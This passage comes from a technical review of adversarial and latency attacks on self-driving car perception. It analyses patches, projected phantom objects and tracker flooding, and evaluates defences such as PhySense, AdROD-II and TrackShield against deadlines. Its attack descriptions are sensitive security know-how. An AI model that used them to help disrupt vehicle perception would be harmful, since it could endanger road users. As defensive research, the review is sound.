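The best pairs consisted of similar networks, even though an attack on one then also damages the other. An attack on one detector lowered its accuracy from 30.2% to 0.18%, and that of a similar segmentation network from 19.8% to 1.5%. The check still worked because the networks made different mistakes. However, it then shows only that something is wrong, since neither network gives the car a usable result.

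Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that makes both networks fail and pushes their wrong answers towards each other. It raised the average consistency score of attacked pictures to 0.52, from 0.10 when only the detector was attacked. Clean pictures averaged 0.91. The check's area under the curve fell to 95%, so it still separated most attacked pictures from clean ones.

These attacks disturb the whole picture, and a patch that hides one object is harder to detect with this score. If both networks normally find 12 objects and a patch hides one of them from the detector, the score is 2 × 11 / (11 + 12) = 0.96, which is higher than the average for clean pictures. Comparing the results object by object would reveal the missing one, but it would also raise an alarm whenever only one network misses an object in ordinary traffic.

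The check did better in a road test with a printed stop sign. As a test vehicle approached from 50 metres, the detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found it, and the check logged an alert in real time. A missing sign lowers the score much more when few other objects are in view. The researchers optimised the sign against the detector only, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a printed pattern fooled both networks.

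### Comparing cameras and other sensors

Cameras with overlapping views should show the same scene. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a small network that compares images from three such cameras and from two successive frames. It classifies the input as clean or as one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects inserted into the image data. In the CARLA simulator, such attacks lowered two models' driving scores by up to 99%.

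These attacks all tamper with the camera or its data. But a patch on a stop sign is a physical object, so every camera shows it in the right place and it moves correctly from frame to frame. This kind of check would therefore detect few inconsistencies.

Sahu and colleagues also found that disturbing only some frames was enough to cause severe failures. An attacker with a flashing lamp could in principle hide an object in two of every three frames without ever triggering AdROD-II. A tracker that had already confirmed the object would bridge gaps that short.

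A printed pattern is less useful to an attacker if the car compares camera and LiDAR data, because LiDAR measures shape and distance. If the camera's detector reports a clear road where LiDAR shows something the size of a pedestrian, the mismatch is good reason to suspect an attack. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses consistency over space and time to detect spoofed sensor data. For a road sign, though, LiDAR can only confirm that a flat panel is standing at the roadside, not what it shows.

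One object can also fool both camera and LiDAR. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Cao and colleagues, who altered the shape of a traffic cone to hide it from both sensors. The attacker needs neither a laser nor precise timing, because both sensors measure the same misleading shape.

### Comparing an object with what physics allows

PhySense, the defence that Yu and colleagues developed, asks whether an object's label fits its physical properties. It first estimates a three-dimensional box around each object from the camera pictures, then collects several kinds of evidence:

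- The object's size and surface texture, since a car is larger than a pedestrian and is made of metal.
- Its behaviour over time, such as turning or changing lanes.
- Its effect on others, since a driver following a car keeps a distance from it even if the detector has labelled the car as a person.

PhySense uses a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels all objects together, to find the labels that best fit this evidence. If the model's label for an object differs from the detector's, PhySense reports an attack and suggests the model's label instead.

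On two driving datasets and simulated drives, PhySense detected at least 99.65% of the wrong labels and suggested the right one for at least 98%. It disputed none of the correct labels in the KITTI dataset, but about 5% in the other dataset and the simulated drives. That 5% is per object, so a car on a street with 20 objects would have one false alarm on average. Most of these errors confused cars with trucks, which would rarely change how the self-driving car should drive. A manufacturer could ignore disputes between those two labels, but an attacker could then swap them without raising an alarm.

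The check took 37 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. Its steps would take about 70 milliseconds if run one after another, and more than half of that time goes to analysing texture in eight small areas of each object. Using one area instead of eight lowered the share of correctly suggested labels only from 98.3% to 95.2%, so a version that needs less computation seems feasible. Most of the work runs on the general-purpose processor, which leaves the graphics processor free for the detector. However, the texture analysis takes longer when more objects are in view.

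Yu and colleagues also recorded 8.6 hours of video with a Tesla Model 3, including drives behind vehicles carrying patterns that were printed, shown on screens or projected. PhySense did almost as well on these recordings as on the datasets, with a few more errors when traffic blocked the view. The screens and projector often failed to fool the detector outdoors in daylight, so they ran those tests in the dark or indoors.

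Attackers who knew about PhySense had limited success. Of the patterns they aimed at its texture and behaviour analysis, 12.0% got past it on at least one object, compared with 7.0% of those found by a search that used only its final output as feedback. That search was slow because it tried each candidate pattern on all the training examples, and Yu and colleagues accept that an attacker with more time could do better.

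PhySense also needs a bounding box to examine, so it has nothing to check when a patch hides a pedestrian completely and the detector reports no object. AdROD-II has the opposite limitation, since it reacts to objects that vanish but not to false ones.

A related check, *VOGUES* by Muller, Man and colleagues, uses pose estimation to locate the parts of a body or object and matches them to the detector's and tracker's results. The check helps only if the pattern that fools the detector doesn't also fool pose estimation, and its developers designed it with this in mind.

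| Check | What it compares | Attacks detected | False alarms | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, as tested by Yu and colleagues | Label and movement | 95.9% | 23.3% of objects | Not given |
| Multi-task consistency | Detector and segmentation | 99.9% of attacked pictures (best pair) | Not given | 50 ms, both networks included |
| PhySense | Label and physical evidence | 99.65–100% | 0–5% of objects | 37 ms on a desktop computer |
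| AdROD-II's alarm | Predicted and actual detections | Not given separately | Not given separately | 0.4 ms on a Jetson AGX Xavier |

The detection rates aren't comparable, because each check was tested against different attacks. The checks also differ widely in running time. AdROD-II's alarm adds almost no processing time per frame, while PhySense takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames of a typical camera and keeps up only by processing several frames at once.

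### What AdROD-II does after the alarm

Once the alarm is triggered, AdROD-II starts generating random variants of the detector, as AdROD-I does on every frame. It runs them one at a time and accepts only boxes that match the predicted position of a missing object. It stops for that frame when it has found every object on the watch list. This saves time and avoids most of the false boxes that a large ensemble produces. If it fails to find an object for long enough, it issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

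On the private road, the patch took effect in frame 126 of the recording, and the ensemble started in frame 128, after the third miss. Over the whole approach, the patch hid the sign about twice as often as it did with AdROD-I. In the security challenge, the two versions of the patch succeeded in 34.5% and 34.4% of frames, which was also higher than with AdROD-I.

### Does the average meet the deadline?

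If AdROD-II runs k generated detectors on a frame, the total overhead is:

1.21 · k + 1.03 (in units of λ)

The frame rates that Wu and colleagues report for AdROD-II imply that λ is about 14.1 milliseconds. The table compares the resulting times with two limits. The first is the 100-millisecond deadline that Lin and colleagues proposed. The second is the 60 milliseconds that remain for one camera's detector and defence if other perception work takes 40.

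| Generated detectors | Overhead | Time | Within 100 ms? | Within 60 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no alarm) | 1.03λ | 15 ms | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 2.24λ | 32 ms | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3.45λ | 49 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Average under attack (about 3.3) | 5.08λ | 72 ms | Yes | No |
| 5 | 7.08λ | 100 ms | Just | No |
| 10 (the maximum) | 13.13λ | 185 ms | No | No |

AdROD-II averages 13.9 frames per second under attack, or 72 milliseconds per frame, which doesn't show that every frame meets the 100-millisecond deadline. Wu and colleagues conclude from this average that the system meets the deadline, but the average would be the same if about three quarters of the frames needed one generated detector and the rest needed all ten. A quarter of the results would then take 185 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 2 metres. Even a frame that takes the average time leaves only 28 milliseconds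 for image preparation, tracking and fusion.

AdROD-II runs all ten detectors when it can't find a missing object, which tends to happen when the patch is especially effective. This also happens without an attacker. If the detector briefly reports a car that isn't there, the ensemble searches for that car once the false box vanishes, running all ten detectors on every frame until the search ends.

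The scheduler, the software that divides the computer's time among programs, therefore has to reserve enough time for the slowest case. If the manufacturer's safety argument relies on all ten detectors in the ensemble, that means 185 milliseconds for each defended frame, 171 of them for the ensemble. The test board can't do this within a 100-millisecond deadline. Fitting the work into 60 milliseconds would require a chip about three times as fast, and most of the extra capacity would be idle in normal driving.

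Alternatively, the manufacturer could limit the ensemble to two detectors, which take 49 milliseconds. This would weaken the defence, though perhaps not by much. With Faster R-CNN, AdROD-II cut the patch's success rate from 63.5% to 13.7% with at most two generated versions and to 7.1% with at most four. Or the manufacturer could pass on the ordinary detector's result on time and add any recovered objects when the ensemble finishes. The planner would then have to handle objects that can appear in its list 185 milliseconds after the camera recorded them.

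### Borrowing time from other programs

The reserved time need not be wasted if other programs can use it until an alarm is raised. Mixed-criticality scheduling allows this. The computer normally runs all its programs, but in an emergency it switches to a mode that guarantees that critical programs meet their deadlines and may delay or stop the others.

*ARES* (Park, Baek and Lee, 2025) applies this idea to certified detection, which tests many masked copies of a picture. The car normally runs a fast detector with little protection and switches to the slow, certified one only when it detects an attack. One part of ARES records when the attack occurs and manages the programs running during the switch. Another assigns priorities and checks in advance whether every program will meet its deadline.

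ARES processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline. In tests with randomly generated sets of programs, the share for which the analysis could guarantee that every deadline would be met was 40.8% to 62.9% higher. Such a guarantee is more useful to a carmaker than an average frame rate because it also covers the switch and the heavier mode.

Running a slow defence on only some frames raises the average frame rate but does not shorten the time each of those frames takes. If a car ran ObjectSeeker, at 96.6λ, on 1% of frames and the ordinary detector, at 1λ, on the rest, the average would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 96.6 = 1.96λ, or 28 milliseconds. Each protected frame would still take almost 1.4 seconds and would miss a 100-millisecond deadline however the work was scheduled.

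A deadline guarantee also doesn't ensure that the car switches modes when it should. If the alarm misses an attack, the fast, unprotected detector keeps running and still meets its deadlines.

Switching on ObjectSeeker may not help even when a cheap check detects the attack, because ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only single patches. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered the whole scene with a hostile texture in simulation. The share of people the detector found fell by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 with ObjectSeeker.

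### Does the car stop in time?

Wu and colleagues used a closed-loop simulation, in which perception errors affect how the car drives, to test whether AdROD-II reacts early enough. The driving system was OpenCDA, connected to the CARLA simulator. The car approached a stop sign with a patch at 20 to 40 km/h, and perception and control ran 20 times per second. To filter out brief false detections, the car started braking only after detecting the sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive.

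Without a patch, the car always stopped before the line. With one, the undefended car missed more stops the faster it drove. Neither version of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none and AdROD-II rarely missed one. Matching the patch's brightness more closely to its surroundings weakens the attack, and AdROD-II then missed none at 40 km/h either. The undefended car still missed more than half of its stops at one of these weaker settings.

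At 20 to 35 km/h, AdROD-II stopped slightly farther from the line than AdROD-I. Once AdROD-II's ensemble starts, it searches for the sign in a known location, while AdROD-I has to wait until its detectors disagree clearly enough. This advantage disappeared at 40 km/h because AdROD-II's wait for three missed frames used up too much of the braking distance.

The wait is longer when perception runs more slowly. The last column of the table assumes that the sign is detectable for a stretch of 8 metres before the patch takes effect, as it was on the private road between 20 and 12 metres.

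| Perception rate | Duration of three frames | Distance at 40 km/h | Frames in 8 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 150 ms | 1.7 m | 14 |
| 10 per second | 300 ms | 3.3 m | 7 |
| 5 per second | 600 ms | 6.7 m | 3 or 4 |

That explains AdROD-II's extra misses at 40 km/h when perception ran at 5 to 10 frames per second. It had fewer chances to detect the sign before the patch hid it, and a track can't be lost unless the sign has been detected at least once. After the alarm, the car may also need up to three new detections before it brakes. At 5 frames per second, three missed detections and three new ones take 1.2 seconds, in which the car travels 13 metres.

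AdROD-II's ensemble therefore affects the outcome mainly when the detector finds the sign once or twice and then loses it. If the detector finds the sign in three frames early on, the car brakes without the defence's help. If it never finds the sign, the alarm never goes off.

A rate of 5 frames per second is close to the 5.4 that the test board reaches with all ten detectors. But the simulation was too strict in one respect, because it kept perception slow for the whole approach, whereas a real car would track the sign at full speed until the alarm. It may also have been too lenient, because Wu and colleagues describe a lower rate of results but no extra delay for each one.

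### An object hidden from the first frame

AdROD-II can't flag the loss of an object it has never detected. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that hiding an object continuously is difficult. Their road test supports this for a stop sign first seen from far away, but less so for a pedestrian wearing a patch who steps out from behind a van. On the private road, the patch was most effective between 8 and 4 metres, so an object that first appears at that distance could be hidden from the start.

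The paper suggests running the ensemble periodically as a fallback but does not test this. Running all ten detectors on every twentieth frame would raise the average overhead only from 1.03λ to about 1.64λ, or 23 milliseconds. At 20 frames per second, that is one check per second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres. A stop sign visible from 40 metres would get about three checks. With the pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the car has 0.29 seconds before it must brake. Usually no check would start in that time, and one that did would take 185 milliseconds.

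A periodic check also can't use AdROD-II's main shortcut, because without a track there is no predicted position to compare new boxes with. Accepting every box would bring back the false detections. The program would have to select boxes by how much the detectors disagree, as AdROD-I does, so it couldn't stop after the first one or two detectors. The car could use a map of stop signs to decide where to run the checks, but it couldn't use a map to predict where a pedestrian will step out.

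Comparing the detector with LiDAR or a segmentation network doesn't require an earlier track, so either comparison could start the ensemble for a pedestrian the detector has never reported, as long as the pattern doesn't fool both the detector and the system it is compared with. The car would then have to run two checks on every frame, and each would add false alarms.

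## Can an attacker make perception miss its deadline, and can this be prevented?

An attacker can delay perception by presenting the camera with patterns that the detector mistakes for objects. In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues slowed a perception system until its P99 latency reached 190.9 milliseconds, and their defence reduced it to 48.8 milliseconds. But the defended system also lost almost every real object, so its results would have been of little use to a car even though they arrived on time.

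### How phantom objects slow perception

This kind of attack keeps the image the same size but gives a later processing step far more items to handle. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* calls this intermediate-work amplification. The survey finds the same mechanism in attacks on language models, where the extra items are tokens the model has to generate.

In a detector with NMS, the items are candidate boxes. The attacker looks for a pattern that lifts the confidence of thousands of weak candidates above the threshold. Small boxes that lie apart work best, because NMS deletes only overlapping boxes and has to go on comparing the rest. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can't Slow Me Down*, model the running time t of NMS for n boxes like this:

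t = t₀ if n ≤ N

t = a·n² if n > N

The constants t₀, a and N depend on the hardware. Extra boxes add no time while the total is below N. Above N, doubling the number of boxes quadruples the time. On the Jetson boards tested, the main bottleneck was calculating the overlaps between boxes. On desktop graphics cards, it was transferring data between the graphics processor and the general-purpose processor, so a faster graphics processor alone doesn't solve the problem.

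Latency can still rise much less than the number of comparisons. According to the survey, the strongest version of the Groundswell attack increased the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, which in the worst case means about 36,000 times as many comparisons. Latency less than tripled, because a graphics processor can make many comparisons at once.

The tracker is harder to protect because it keeps tracks from earlier frames. Suppose the detector passes on at most 5 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps an unmatched track for 4 frames. With two pedestrians in view and no attack, the tracker compares 2 tracks with 2 boxes, or 4 pairs. Now suppose an attacker makes all 5 boxes phantoms and places them somewhere new in each frame, so that none matches an existing track.

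| Frame | Tracks in memory | New boxes | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 5 and later | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The tracker now has 25 times its normal work, although the detector never exceeded its limit of 5 boxes. In general, if the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for R frames and the detector passes on at most D boxes, the attacker can create about R·D tracks and R·D² pairs. With Gu and colleagues' settings of 30 frames and 500 boxes, that would be 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million pairs per frame.

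SlowTrack, the attack by Ma and colleagues, exploits this memory. It divides the picture into regions and fills one region with phantoms for the H consecutive frames the tracker needs to confirm them. It then moves to the next region, returning to each earlier one just before its tracks expire. This can keep up to R − H + 1 regions full of phantom tracks, or 28 if R is 30 and H is 3.

### One slow step and the whole pipeline

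The first attacks of this kind targeted NMS. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) presents a fixed pattern that adds phantom objects to many pictures. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) focused on small computers and reported that a single picture could take up to ten times as long to process.

Later studies often report two slowdowns, one for the attacked step and one for the whole pipeline, and the first is usually much larger. If a step normally takes a share s of the processing time and the attack makes it k times slower, the pipeline becomes this many times slower:

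1 + s · (k − 1)

In the *TrackShield* experiments on a Jetson AGX Orin, tracking normally took 3.27 milliseconds, about 8% of the time per frame. The attack slowed tracking to 139.90 milliseconds, a factor of 43, but slowed the whole pipeline by a factor of only 4.5.

Ma and colleagues report slowing tracking by an average factor of 453.8 and the pipeline by 28.4. Their times in milliseconds are more useful for judging the danger. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, the four pipelines they tested took between 621 and 4,101 milliseconds per frame under attack. The one they considered most typical of self-driving cars took 1,082 milliseconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 12 metres in that time, which is the distance to the pedestrian in the earlier town example.

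| Attack and tracker | Hardware | Slowdown of tracking | Slowdown of pipeline | Pipeline latency under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack, average of four pipelines | Three graphics cards | 453.8× | 28.4× | 555–4,101 ms |
| SlowTrack code without a limit on pixel changes, ByteTrack | Jetson AGX Orin | 43× | 4.5× | 190.9 ms (P99) |
| TrackFlood, 8 steps of 255, ByteTrack | Jetson AGX Orin | 2.04× | 1.47× | 10 ms (P99) |
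| TrackFlood, 8 steps of 255, OC-SORT | Jetson AGX Orin | 2.91× | 2.11× | 26 ms (P99) |
| TrackFlood, 32 steps of 255, OC-SORT | Jetson AGX Orin | Not given | 13.54× | 109 ms (P99) |

Ma and colleagues injected such delays into Baidu's Apollo driving system in two simulated scenarios, one with another vehicle changing lanes and one at a junction with a stop sign. The car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%) with SlowTrack's delays. With the shorter delays caused by other attacks, it crashed in 20% of runs for Phantom Sponges and 41% for Overload. It never crashed without an attack.

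These runs show how dangerous a delay of this length is, but not that anyone could cause it on a street. SlowTrack changes the pixels of each frame directly and requires full knowledge of the detector. The slowdown was even larger in a preliminary test with a patch, which was also digital.

### Phantom objects made of light

Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, carried out the attack outdoors with a projector. Their system, DetStorm, has a prepared pattern for each of 119 kinds of surface, such as roads, walls and parked cars. The attacker's camera films the scene, a network identifies and locates the surfaces, and the software combines the matching patterns into one image for the projector. A laptop can update this image 22 to 30 times per second.

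The researchers carried out 34 attacks in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daylight, while a person drove the target car. They recorded the car's camera footage and later replayed it with the car stationary, so they could time the same attacks on several processors.

| Hardware | Normal latency | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 130 ms | 7,170 ms | 8,100 ms |
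| Jetson TX2 | 110 ms | 3,200 ms | 6,050 ms |
| RTX 2080 Ti, the car's own card | 62 ms | 1,790 ms | 3,000 ms |
| RTX 3070 | 35 ms | 175 ms | 600 ms |
| RTX 3080 | 13 ms | 175 ms | 560 ms |

The often-quoted delay of 8.1 seconds comes from the Jetson Nano, a small board that no carmaker would choose for a self-driving car. On the two fastest cards, the average delay was about 0.17 seconds. Across all the experiments, tracking accounted for 42% of the latency under attack, NMS for 41% and the detector for 17%.

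In a simulation with the Autoware driving system, a stalled vehicle blocked a junction and the attacker projected the pattern onto it. Delays of 0.27 seconds or more always led to hard braking or a collision. In clear weather, LiDAR detected the vehicle at the last moment and the car braked at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. In rain, LiDAR missed the vehicle and the car hit it. The average delay on the two fastest cards was below 0.27 seconds, but the longest delays were about twice that.

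The attack works only if surfaces the projector can light make up at least half of the camera's view and the light is much brighter than its surroundings. The outdoor attacks worked at up to 8 metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds, but the attacker could mount the projector on a vehicle and follow the target.

DetStorm also requires knowledge of the exact detector. A pattern made for the small version of YOLOv5 did not slow the medium version or any other detector in the tests. However, 63% of the transferred patterns made the detector miss real objects, so a failed latency attack can still work as an integrity attack.

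### Do detectors without NMS solve the problem?

Removing NMS protects the detector but leaves the tracker exposed. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues attacked three detectors without NMS, whose own running time stayed constant. They optimised one fixed pattern for each detector on KITTI driving videos, then applied it to frames not used in the optimisation.

When the pattern changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, the pipeline with the ByteTrack tracker became only 1.09 to 1.47 times slower, and no frame missed a deadline of 33 milliseconds. Serious delays required changes of up to 32 steps. ByteTrack with the YOLOv10 detector then missed 62% of its deadlines, and OC-SORT, which needs more time to match boxes, missed all of them.

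The effect also depends on how busy the scene is. One of the detectors, RT-DETR, can output at most 300 boxes, which makes it hard to flood in an empty scene. In dense traffic, it output 22.8 objects per frame without the attack and 65.4 with one version of the pattern. Tracking became 2.22 times slower, the largest slowdown of the three detectors in that test, but the whole pipeline became only 1.22 times slower because RT-DETR takes most of the time.

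Many of these phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and dining tables, which a simple filter could discard before tracking. Gu and colleagues did not test an attacker who creates only phantom cars and pedestrians.

In the experiments, the detector and tracker ran one after the other. In a car that processes several frames at once, a slower tracker might not reduce the frame rate until it takes longer than the detector. After that, the frame rate would fall in proportion to the tracker's slowdown, which is larger than the slowdowns measured for the whole pipeline.

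### The dispute over practicality

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, in *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), conclude that attacks on NMS are "just fantasy" in their current form. They built a framework called EVADE and used it to test four attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, across 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and three datasets.

The attacks didn't produce the slowdowns their developers had claimed, and they didn't transfer between YOLO versions or between sizes of the same version. Fixed patterns made for one set of driving images failed on another. The researchers concluded that if NMS runs on the graphics processor, no attack could create enough boxes to exceed a latency budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

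This is strong evidence that the attacks don't transfer between networks, and Muller and colleagues found the same. An attacker therefore has to obtain the exact network in the target car, and a software update that installs a retrained network would probably make an existing pattern useless. However, converting the network to another file format doesn't stop the attacks, and Overload also worked on 8-bit networks.

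*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out that the conclusion about hardware is weaker. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long NMS takes with various numbers of artificial boxes and compared the results with the number of boxes a model can produce, rather than timing every attack on every platform. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 boxes to NMS and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. When NMS ran on the general-purpose processor, an attack could cause a delay of up to 2 seconds on YOLOv5, while the delay on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds.

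Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of deadline. Wang and colleagues found that Phantom Sponges and Overload pushed processing beyond 33 milliseconds even on an A100, a powerful data-centre card. Both findings can be true, since a delay can be longer than 33 milliseconds but shorter than 100. A deadline of up to 500 milliseconds is too long for a car, because a car travelling at 40 km/h with the pedestrian 12 metres ahead has 290 milliseconds for the whole reaction, brakes included.

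DetStorm's results are harder to reconcile with the verdict. It caused an average delay of 1.79 seconds on the RTX 2080 Ti, with NMS running on the graphics card. If NMS caused 41% of that delay, its average share, it added about 0.7 seconds. EVADE did not test DetStorm because its code was not public, although Monteuuis and Petit had helped to develop DetStorm. They argue that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges but did not measure this.

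EVADE also tests only the detector, not whether phantoms overload the tracker, which is the main target of SlowTrack and TrackFlood. A carmaker can therefore treat attacks on NMS as unlikely to work against an unknown detector on a fast chip, but it still has to limit the tracker's workload.

### Training the detector against phantom boxes

Wang and colleagues trained detectors to ignore the patterns that create phantoms. They noticed that phantoms appear more easily on the background, such as road or sky, than on real objects. Their method, Underload, therefore puts these patterns mainly on the background during adversarial training.

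The hardware determines how robust the detector has to become. For n boxes, NMS must finish in the time left after the network has run:

α·n²/S + β·n/B < T − T_d

Here S is the speed at which the graphics processor compares boxes, B is the bandwidth between the two processors, T is the time available per frame and T_d is the network's running time. The constants α and β come from measurements. At 30 frames per second, a network that takes 13 milliseconds leaves about 20 milliseconds for NMS. Training continues until the attacked detector produces few enough boxes to meet this limit.

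On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, cutting the time per frame from 77 to 23 milliseconds.

The training lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures, especially driving pictures. The accuracy of a small YOLOv5 detector fell from 73.3% to 68.9% on everyday photographs and from 50.7% to 34.6% on BDD, a driving dataset. A newer YOLOv8 detector dropped from 53.4% to 39.3% on BDD. Under the Overload attack, the YOLOv8 detector's accuracy was 36.0% with the training and 5.7% without it, but to gain this a carmaker would have to accept a much less accurate detector on every ordinary trip.

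The training used patterns that changed each colour value by only 1 step out of 255, so the results provide little evidence about bright projected light. Muller and colleagues also point out that an attacker can compute new patterns for the retrained detector.

The researchers tested this kind of response with image filters. Three blurring filters each removed at least half of the phantoms and kept at least 70% of the real detections. When they included the filter in the optimisation, the new patterns got past it every time.

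Compressing the network doesn't solve the problem either. An 8-bit version of the pipeline ran 7.6% faster than the original in normal operation but 8.1% slower under attack, because compression didn't speed up NMS or tracking.

Checks for wrong results come too late. PercepGuard, for example, recognised DetStorm's phantoms in the Autoware simulation, but it could start only after perception had finished, when the car could no longer avoid the collision.

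### Caps on results and caps on work

A cap on the number of boxes can guarantee a limit on processing time whatever pattern the attacker uses, provided it applies before the slow step, non-maximum suppression (NMS). The widely used Ultralytics software discards low-confidence boxes, then passes at most 30,000 of the rest to NMS, which compares them. A second cap, applied after NMS, limits the output to a maximum number of objects, normally 300.

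EVADE's most effective defence lowered the cap on objects kept per picture from 300 to 10. The four attacks then left 6 to 8 objects per picture instead of 152 to 300. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* argues that this doesn't show that NMS ran any faster, because the cap applied only after NMS had compared all the boxes.

The cap on results reduces the number of boxes that the tracker receives in each frame, but phantom tracks can still accumulate. If the tracker keeps tracks for 30 frames, an attacker who adds 10 boxes per frame can create about 300 tracks and 3,000 track-box pairs. A limit of 10 objects would also make the car ignore some of the objects on any busy street.

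To protect NMS itself, an engineer has to reduce the number of boxes that enter it. In DetStorm's tests, latency dropped quickly once this number fell to about 3,000. But the software keeps the boxes with the highest confidence, so an attacker can push out real objects by raising the confidence of the phantoms. The attacker needs fewer phantoms to do this when the cap on boxes is lower. In an example from Muller and colleagues, a traffic light disappears from the list because hundreds of phantom speed-limit signs rank above it.

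In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues placed a cap between the detector and the tracker, so the cap doesn't depend on the type of detector or tracker used. The table shows the cap's effect under the weaker attack, which is a change of up to 8 steps.

| Detector | Boxes admitted per frame | Normal detections kept | Pipeline slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | No limit | 100% | 1.08× |
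| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | No limit | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

With RT-DETR, a cap of 10 boxes discards more than half of the normal detections to prevent an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines, so it would do more harm than good in that test. The cap is more useful as a guarantee against stronger attacks, but then the engineer should set it to the highest number of boxes that the computer can process before the deadline.

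Such a limit also matters for scheduling, because a deadline guarantee like the one in ARES holds only if no image can make the tracker run longer than the engineers assumed.

### TrackShield's three levels

TrackShield, which Gu and colleagues presented in October 2026, works inside the tracker and limits both the boxes and the tracks that it compares. It monitors six quantities, including the number of tracks in memory, how fast this number grows, and the share of boxes that match an existing track, which tends to be lower for phantoms than for real objects. All six are counts or ratios, so a hot chip or another busy program doesn't trigger an alarm.

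The software learns what is normal for the current scene, since twelve tracks would be unusual on an empty road but not at a crowded junction. It then responds at three levels:

- Level 1 starts as soon as a frame looks abnormal. It allows at most 15 new tracks per frame and chooses those with the highest confidence.
- Level 2 starts when at least three of the last five frames look abnormal. It deletes every track that meets two of three conditions: it is less than three frames old, it has fewer than two matches, or its confidence is below 0.3.
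- Level 3 is always on. Before each matching stage, it limits how many tracks and boxes the tracker may compare.

Level 3 provides the guarantee, and it holds even if the other two levels fail to notice an attack. ByteTrack matches in three stages: it first compares tracks with the confident boxes, then with less confident ones, and finally deals with tracks that it has not yet confirmed. The limits for these stages were 24 tracks and 20 boxes, 4 tracks and 19 boxes, and 2 tracks and 4 boxes. The tracker therefore never compares more than this number of pairs per frame:

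24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

Without the limits, 1,678 tracks and 500 boxes could form 839,000 pairs.

The bound of 564 pairs covers only the matching. It excludes the detector, NMS, and the work of predicting each track's position, sorting the candidates and cleaning up memory. Tracks that level 3 leaves out of the comparison stay in memory, and some never expire in this version of ByteTrack. With level 3 alone, the number of tracks therefore kept growing throughout the test.

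A test with another tracker, BoT-SORT, shows how much this omission can matter. BoT-SORT runs a neural network on every box to recognise objects by their appearance, before TrackShield's limits apply. TrackShield reduced the tracking time under attack from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds, and the appearance network took about 10.85 seconds of that remaining time. The tracker was still far too late, even though the bound on pairs held. A cap between detector and tracker would also have reduced the appearance network's work.

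The three levels together kept latency close to normal with ByteTrack in a test on a Jetson AGX Orin, using video from a public tracking dataset.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | P99 latency of pipeline | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 41.4 ms | 0% |
| No attack, all levels | 20.5 | 4.35 ms | 42.4 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 190.9 ms | 100% |
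| Attack, levels 1 and 2 | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 94.6 ms | 100% |
| Attack, level 3 only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 58.4 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, all levels | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 48.8 ms | 0.7% |

In normal operation, TrackShield adds about one millisecond per frame and slightly lowers tracking accuracy. The threshold for treating a frame as abnormal needs to be chosen carefully. Gu and colleagues used 6. At 4, level 2 was active so often that the tracker missed 9,938 of 12,075 real objects (counted frame by frame) in a video without any attack, compared with 3,860 without TrackShield.

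They also set the limits for the matching stages using clean frames from the same video they later attacked. A car drives through many kinds of scene, so its limits would have to be high enough for the busiest one. Those limits would be higher than the ones in the test and would leave room for more phantoms.

### A punctual result with almost nothing in it

The 1.8 tracks in the last row are far below the 20.5 that the same scene normally produces. To measure the loss, Gu and colleagues replayed 400 frames with the same 12,075 real objects. Under attack and without a defence, the tracker missed 8,263 of them and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, the false objects almost disappeared, but the tracker missed 12,047 real ones and found only 28.

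Level 2 is partly responsible. While the alarm lasts, it deletes each new track in the frame in which it appears, because the track is young and has few matches. A pedestrian who steps into the road during the attack therefore never gets a track. Existing tracks gradually stop matching and expire, and after about 130 frames only one or two remained.

A milder rule, which spared new tracks in their first frame and required fewer matches, did not solve this. About 51 tracks survived and 6,021 false objects returned, but the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real objects. The attack had given the false objects high confidence, so they probably took most of the places that level 3 allows.

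In one crowded video, the attack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2. TrackShield reduced the average to 4, so it may well have done more harm than the attack.

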